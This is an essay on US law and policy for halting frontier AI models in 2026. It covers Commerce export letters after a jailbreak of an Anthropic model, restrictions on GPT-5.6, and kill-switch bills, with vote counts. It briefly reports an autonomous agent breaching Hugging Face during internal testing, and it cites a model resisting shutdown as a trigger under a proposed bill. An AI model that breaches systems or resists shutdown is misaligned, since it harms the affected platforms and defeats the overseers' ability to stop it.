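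If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave a foreign spy nothing that was not already available elsewhere. But Lutnick did not have the results on June 12, and Anthropic ran the tests on its own product. The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it requires and how easy it is to find.

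### The statute Lutnick invoked

Lutnick relied mainly on section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the 2018 law that restored a permanent statutory basis for export controls. He did not need to declare an emergency. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

The section, in the U.S. Code, has two steps. The president must first run a regular process, with several agencies taking part and a period for public notice and comment, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The commerce secretary then sets controls on technology "identified pursuant to" that process, and may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

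Lutnick's letter counts as informing a person, so its form was lawful, but the first step is harder to justify. On a plain reading, the secretary can put interim controls only on technology that the process has already identified, and the House members asked whether anyone had identified these models that way. The government's best answer rests on the word "interim", because a power to act quickly would be of little use if officials first had to seek comments from the public, including foreign intelligence services. Even that reading doesn't settle when the public process has to follow, and Lutnick withdrew the controls before the question came up.

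The section also requires the secretary, when choosing how strict a control should be, to consider which countries face export restrictions and who the likely users are. The June 12 letter set the same license requirement for a Canadian paralegal and a Chinese intelligence officer.

Lutnick's second legal ground was section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets Commerce require a license where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. The law firm Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such a risk, but it found no precedent for using those grounds to impose a license requirement on every foreign person (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

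### Whether access to a model is an export

A more basic objection is that Anthropic had exported nothing. Customers send a request over the internet, the model runs on a server, and they get back an answer without receiving the model's weights. Reddie described this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology stays where it is.

The Commerce Department had itself concluded, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the source code or underlying technology. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. The Biden administration's 2025 rule on AI exports, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, controlled model weights but not remote access to the models.

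A pending bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department lacks the power now. That is weak evidence, because members often propose bills to confirm a power that an agency may already have. In the steel seizure case, the justices gave weight to an amendment that Congress had rejected, but Congress has not rejected this bill.

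The government could also argue that the model's answers are exports. If Fable 5 writes working attack code for someone in Beijing, technical information has crossed the border, and export law has covered such information for decades. This argument is stronger than treating all access as an export, but it supports a narrower control. The letter also covered people who would receive nothing sensitive, such as someone using the model to summarize a contract. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the result as an expansion of export law to target the mere use of a model.

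### What notice and review the company had

The government first contacted Anthropic about the problem on the day of the letter, according to Reuters' source close to the company. Administration officials said Lutnick acted because the company had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Both accounts could be partly true, since Amazon may have raised the problem with Anthropic before officials did. The public launch was only three days old, and no rule required Commerce to hear from the company before acting.

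Other departments did not have to agree either. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. S&P Global (2026) reported that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but that the bureau does not necessarily follow the same process for an is-informed letter, because the letter creates the need for a license and does not grant one.

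That describes how the letters ordinarily work, but it is less persuasive when the letter rests on section 4817, where Congress put an interagency process at the start. Kessler's distinction also has the strange effect that an American company selling one foreign customer access to Fable 5 would have needed a license that four departments might examine, while one department alone could decide to require licenses for the whole world.

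Kessler denied that the letter was "based on a phone call" and would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models. Anthropic says researchers from that center later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Commerce has not published an assessment, so outsiders cannot tell what the center had told Lutnick by June 12.

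A court could have reviewed this, though with difficulty. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its legal power or violated the Constitution, not just that its reasoning was poor.

### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for late June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

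OpenAI complied on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. About 20 companies got the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios also reported that the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* referred only to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on social media that he did not mind extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

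On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch. No statute gave the White House the power to grant or withhold that permission, and no license was involved.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's method | License requirement | License requirement | Request to the company |
| When it intervened | Three days after launch | Three days after launch | Before launch |
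| Customers during the restriction | None | None until June 26, then a government list | About 20 companies at first |
| End of the restriction | June 30 | Eased June 26, ended June 30 | July 8 |

### The framework that the White House did not publish

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the order's August 1 deadline. On August 3 an official confirmed that it was complete and said the White House would discuss it with industry the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

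Parts of the government's framework for reviewing AI models became public. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they keep to themselves, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework does not restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download, once a developer has released them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that this leaves the strongest Chinese models outside the framework, since most of them are open. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, answered that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models because it depends on developers' cooperation.

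Officials have an obvious reason to classify the hacking tests, because publishing them would tell attackers what the government looks for and let developers train their models to pass. But the order required only the benchmarking to be classified, and secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who qualifies, how long a review lasts and how a company can object. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan argues that secrecy favors the large companies that have read it, since the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

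The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments.

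### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Critics on the left and the right use nearly the same words for what happened that summer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) conceded that no single step amounted to licensing but argued that the steps together did. The government had shown that it could take a model away, the next company to launch a model accepted a delay, officials had a say in who got that model first, and the company waited for approval before selling it to everyone else.

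The administration says companies cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI could have declined the request it received, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic addressed one specific risk and was in effect for 18 days. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed well before June to give government testers early access to new models, and Anthropic wants that kind of testing to continue.

Kessler weakened this account at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal", as companies now knew, and could restrict the models of a developer that ignored the order's pathway. A developer facing that prospect has little real choice about taking part. Anthropic's experience suggests that taking part does not reliably protect a developer either, since the company let the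 government test Fable 5 before launch and still had to shut it down.

"Licensing" is still an imprecise word for the arrangement. A licensing law would set the standard a company has to meet, a deadline for the government's answer and a process for appeal. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the current system is "opaque, almost vibes-based," as quoted by PYMNTS. The public evidence for such a system is also fairly thin: one forced shutdown and one delayed launch within the same month. It would be stronger if the government had held back other developers' models since then.

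Some observers suspected that the halt was retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Just Security noted this speculation and pointed out that Commerce had not explained why it singled out Anthropic. If other models could do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, the choice looks selective. But the White House also held back OpenAI, which was on good terms with the Pentagon, and a halt meant to punish Anthropic would probably have lasted longer than 18 days.

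The security case for acting fast deserves more weight than most critics give it. Spies and criminals can use a public model the moment it launches, and nobody can take back attack code it has already written for them. On June 12 officials could not be sure whether Amazon had found a small gap or part of a larger one. If the gap was larger, every day of consultation would have helped attackers. The Center for American Progress accepted that the restriction may have been legitimate and that a different administration might have done something similar. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

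This argument is much stronger for the first few days of the halt than for the rest. By the following week, Anthropic's engineers were meeting with officials nearly every day, and the government could test the bypass itself. The shutdown also weakened security, because for two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from the companies that were using it to find and repair flaws. Israel's High Court reasoned in 2020 that urgency can excuse a thin legal basis at first, but less so as time passes. American export law has no such rule. Lutnick's letter had no expiry date, so the models would have stayed off until he changed his mind, a judge intervened or Congress passed a law over a likely veto.

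Legion dropped its suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) noted, so no judge ruled on the controls. Lutnick withdrew them without giving up the claim that Commerce can impose them, and the department could still send the same kind of letter to another developer.

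## Who can stop or continue a frontier AI model

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut off customers' access to two Anthropic models with only a letter. Anthropic or the companies that host the models could have done the same on their own. Other officials, legislators and judges can stop a model too, though usually more slowly. Far fewer people can make a developer keep running a model it wants to withdraw.

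| Holder | Power to stop a model | Power to keep one running | Speed | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Turn it off or delay training | Keep serving it unless the law forbids it | Hours | The developer |
| Cloud hosts | Suspend the developer's service | None without the developer's consent | Hours to days | The host, or the developer by moving |
| Commerce Department | Require an export license | None | Same day | The secretary, the president, a court, Congress |
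| Pentagon | Drop it and bar it from defense contracts | Keep an installed copy, perhaps compel supply | Days to weeks | The secretary, the president, a court, Congress |
| President | Order agencies to drop it, or press the developer to wait | Decline to enforce a ban, perhaps compel supply | Same day | The president, a court, Congress |
| Congress | Ban or limit it by law | Require or protect it by law | Weeks to years | A court, a later Congress |
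| States | Sue under state law | None | Weeks to years | A court, Congress |
| Courts | Order a company to stop | Suspend a government order | Weeks to years | A higher court, sometimes Congress |

### The companies

The developer can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of Lutnick's letter. Customers normally rent access to a model under terms that let the developer change or withdraw it. The developer cannot reach a copy on the customer's own systems, such as the military's version of Claude.

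A developer can also delay a model before training begins. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve its own security and the next model's alignment. No law required the delay, and Anthropic can end it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

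The delay probably gains very little time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

He expected more from a second experiment, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next one. He estimated that continuing this while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. These are forecasts of something that has never happened, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. But slowing the research itself plausibly matters more than moving one training run.

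A company that pauses alone also has to worry about its rivals. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Cloud hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google run many of the models that developers sell. Their contracts usually let them suspend a customer that breaks the law or their rules. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Amazon used such terms to suspend Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters. Parler went offline about a day after Amazon gave notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's hosting, and the site returned about five weeks later with another host.

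A leading AI developer usually has more than one host, so losing one would not take its models offline everywhere. But few companies have enough chips to replace a large host quickly. A host that stores a model's weights could physically keep the model running after the developer withdrew it, but doing so would break the host's contract unless the government ordered the host to continue.

### The federal executive

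The Commerce Department can send another letter like the ones it sent in June, and the letter would again take effect on arrival and last until the secretary withdrew it. It might affect fewer people, though, because a developer with citizenship checks, which Anthropic lacked in June, could keep serving Americans.

The Pentagon can stop using a model and can use the 2018 supply chain law to keep it out of defense contracts. Secretary Pete Hegseth signed two supply chain designations against Anthropic a week after threatening the company. Neither designation stopped the public from using Claude.

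The Pentagon is better placed than anyone else in government to keep a model running, because it has copies that the developer cannot switch off. If the military kept using its copy after a contract ended, the developer could sue. But federal law limits copyright owners to money when the government infringes, so a judge probably could not order the military to stop on copyright grounds. The Pentagon could also try to compel further supply under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do.

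The president can overrule both secretaries and tell every agency to drop a product. After proclaiming a war or a threat of war, the president can also close or take control of facilities for wire communication under the Communications Act of 1934. Nobody has tested this power on AI, and no court has decided whether a data center counts as such a facility.

Some of the president's influence does not depend on formal orders. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June because White House offices asked it to. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on superintelligence has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

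The president can also keep a model available by not enforcing a ban, as Trump did for TikTok.

### Congress, the states and the courts

Congress can ban a model by name. The D.C. Circuit upheld the TikTok law and rejected the argument that it was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial. The TikTok bill took about seven weeks from introduction to signature, which is fast for Congress. A single chamber can refuse to fund agencies' use of a model, but that does not affect private customers.

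States have less direct power. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI safety laws, which mainly cover transparency, audits and incident reporting. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A state attorney general can still ask a judge to stop a product that breaks consumer protection or other general laws. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

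Judges can act only when somebody sues. In March, Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after filing, and the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to deny a similar request. The June export controls ended before a judge could rule on them.

If a judge cancels a government order that stopped a model, the ruling does not require the developer to offer it again. Judges can sometimes shut a model down in private lawsuits. Copyright law, for example, lets a court order the destruction of infringing copies, and *The New York Times* asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models in 2023.

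### Released weights

Nobody can pause a model after its weights are public. Anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy without the developer, and a copy on a disconnected machine cannot receive commands or updates. The developer can stop distributing the weights, and websites can remove them, but that only slows their spread.

Cloud hosts have some influence over the use of open models, because running a large model for many users takes a lot of expensive hardware. If the major hosts refused to run a particular open model, using it at scale would get harder, but they could not stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group with its own chips.

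The government's main chance to pause an open model is before release, and even that may be difficult. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating these models. Many of the strongest open models come from China, where an American order against the developer would have little effect.

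### The 2026 bills

Several bills would give the executive clearer power to stop a model, but none had become law by early December. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month.

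| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Commerce secretary |
| What justifies an order | An incident that has happened, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a model resisting shutdown | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| How long it lasts | No limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
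| First review | The secretary answers an appeal within five days | The secretary holds a hearing and decides within 30 days |
| Court review | D.C. Circuit | Federal trial court in Washington, after the order becomes final |
| Role of Congress | Receives a report | Receives a copy within three days |
| Largest fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the secretary order anything from slowing a model to shutting it down, in proportion to the incident. It would also require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

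The bill defines an incident narrowly. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach started in an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The bill probably would not have covered that breach or the Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5, since in the jailbreak the model did what its users asked and nobody had been hurt.

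Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January. In November, House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post, so he will have more say over the agenda if the bill has to wait for the next Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary act before any harm occurs. If the secretary issues a provisional order without warning, the developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has up to 30 days after that to decide. The order lapses on day 45 unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts another 90 days. The secretary can renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts.

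Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June halt, which lasted 18 days, would have ended before any judge could consider whether the evidence justified it. In return, the developer would get three rights that Anthropic did not have in June: a written explanation, a list of conditions for lifting the order, and a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify it.

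The FRONTIER Act's July text also made its procedure the only way any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress wrote a similar clause into FISA in 1978. But a secretary could avoid the new limits by giving another reason, such as the risk of foreign military use that Lutnick cited in June.

The two newest proposals would do more to control releases. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require a new regulator in the Commerce Department to approve an advanced model before release, so a model would stay off the market if the regulator did nothing. Hashim and colleagues observed that this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

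The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would start almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

Rep. Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that ban. The revision would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

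This gives critics part of what they asked for. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the Senate to let states go beyond federal rules and to have the government set binding safety standards. The FRONTIER Act still has no such standards.

### Disclosure, review and a vote

Developers also want rules for these decisions. Amodei supports letting the government block both the release and internal use of a dangerous model, but wants a defined process that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Publishing orders would help outsiders check whether officials treat companies alike. The FRONTIER Act would require publication of final orders, with redactions for trade secrets and national security, but not of provisional orders, which do the most damage at the start.

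A procedure can also be so demanding that it protects dangerous models. When a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill could make it legally harder to block a model than it is now. The government can currently issue an export letter with very little justification, so almost any statutory process would slow it down in some cases. That delay may be justified, but supporters of a new process should acknowledge it.

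Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the July FRONTIER text gives Congress a vote on whether an order continues. Because of the *Chadha* ruling, Congress could either disapprove an order by joint resolution, which the president could veto, or require orders to expire unless both chambers approve them.

### Counting the votes on a 30-day pause

Suppose a law lets the commerce secretary pause a model for 30 days, after which the pause ends unless both chambers of Congress approve an extension. The president presumably supports the pause and would sign the extension. If everyone votes, the extension needs 218 representatives and either 51 senators or 50 senators and the vice president. Opponents can end the pause with 218 representatives or 51 senators, or by keeping the measure off the floor in either chamber.

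Now suppose the pause lasts until Congress disapproves it over the president's veto.

| Rule for the pause | Votes to keep the model off | Votes to let it return |
|---|---|---|
| Ends after 30 days unless Congress approves | 218 representatives and 51 senators | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Continues until Congress disapproves over a veto | 146 representatives or 34 senators | 290 representatives and 67 senators |

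If between 146 and 217 representatives support the pause, the model comes back after 30 days under the first rule and stays off under the second, no matter how the Senate votes.

These counts hold only if the law guarantees a quick vote without a filibuster. Otherwise, 41 senators could end the pause under the first rule by refusing to close debate. A pause that most members support could also lapse for unrelated reasons, as Section 702 did in June.

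A 30-day limit is a weak constraint on an executive who wants to evade it. It would not have affected the June halt, and a secretary could let a pause expire and issue a new one the next morning, much as Eric Adams kept New York City's jail law suspended with five-day orders. The FRONTIER Act guards against this by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

### Counting the votes on forced deployment

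The same vote counts apply when a developer wants to withdraw a model and the president orders it to keep the model running. If the order expires after 30 days unless Congress approves it, the president needs 218 representatives and 51 senators to extend it. Without those votes, the developer can switch the model off. If the order stays in force until Congress overrides a veto to end it, 146 representatives could keep the model running even if the developer, the other 289 representatives and the entire Senate oppose the order.

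It would be a mistake to treat the two orders alike, because the errors have different costs.

A mistaken pause costs revenue and takes a useful tool away from customers, but the developer can turn the model back on. If a model that should have been off helps someone carry out a devastating attack, nobody can undo the harm. This is a reason to set a shorter time limit on forced deployment than on a pause.

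Withdrawing a model can also be dangerous, for example if a hospital or a military unit depends on it. A short compulsory handover would remove most of that risk. Trump gave some agencies six months to replace Claude, which suggests that 30 days might be too short for the hardest cases.

None of the bills would settle whether the president can force a developer to keep a model running. The Kill Switch Act covers only orders to slow or stop a model. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause applies to actions that limit a developer, so the president could still try to compel a developer to continue under the Defense Production Act.

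### The argument for wide executive discretion

Legislators have trouble defining dangers in advance. The Kill Switch Act, for example, has a gap for incidents that start in testing, even though its sponsors introduced it days after such an incident. A broadly worded power would have covered that breach. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait is also very long given the current pace of AI development.

Officials may have to rely on evidence they cannot show to all 535 members of Congress, such as classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and they have to decide before the science is settled. Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable for now, but that it is still better to have a government able to make them than to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) similarly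 argues that the security of AI labs is a national security responsibility and should not be left to private business decisions.

A rule that ends a pause unless Congress approves it is also vulnerable to lobbying. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would have a month to persuade one chamber to do nothing, which is much easier than persuading it to pass something.

These are good reasons to let the executive start a pause on thin evidence. Most of them are weaker reasons to let it extend the pause indefinitely, because after a month officials have had time to test the model and brief the relevant committees in secret. An executive with discretion to pause a model can also choose not to. An administration that wants a model for its own purposes could leave it running even if it is dangerous, or press the developer to remove its safeguards.

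The lobbying objection is harder to answer. Congress could require a recorded vote before day 30, so that members could not end a pause by staying silent. But the House has already changed its rules to avoid votes on national emergencies, and it could avoid this vote the same way.
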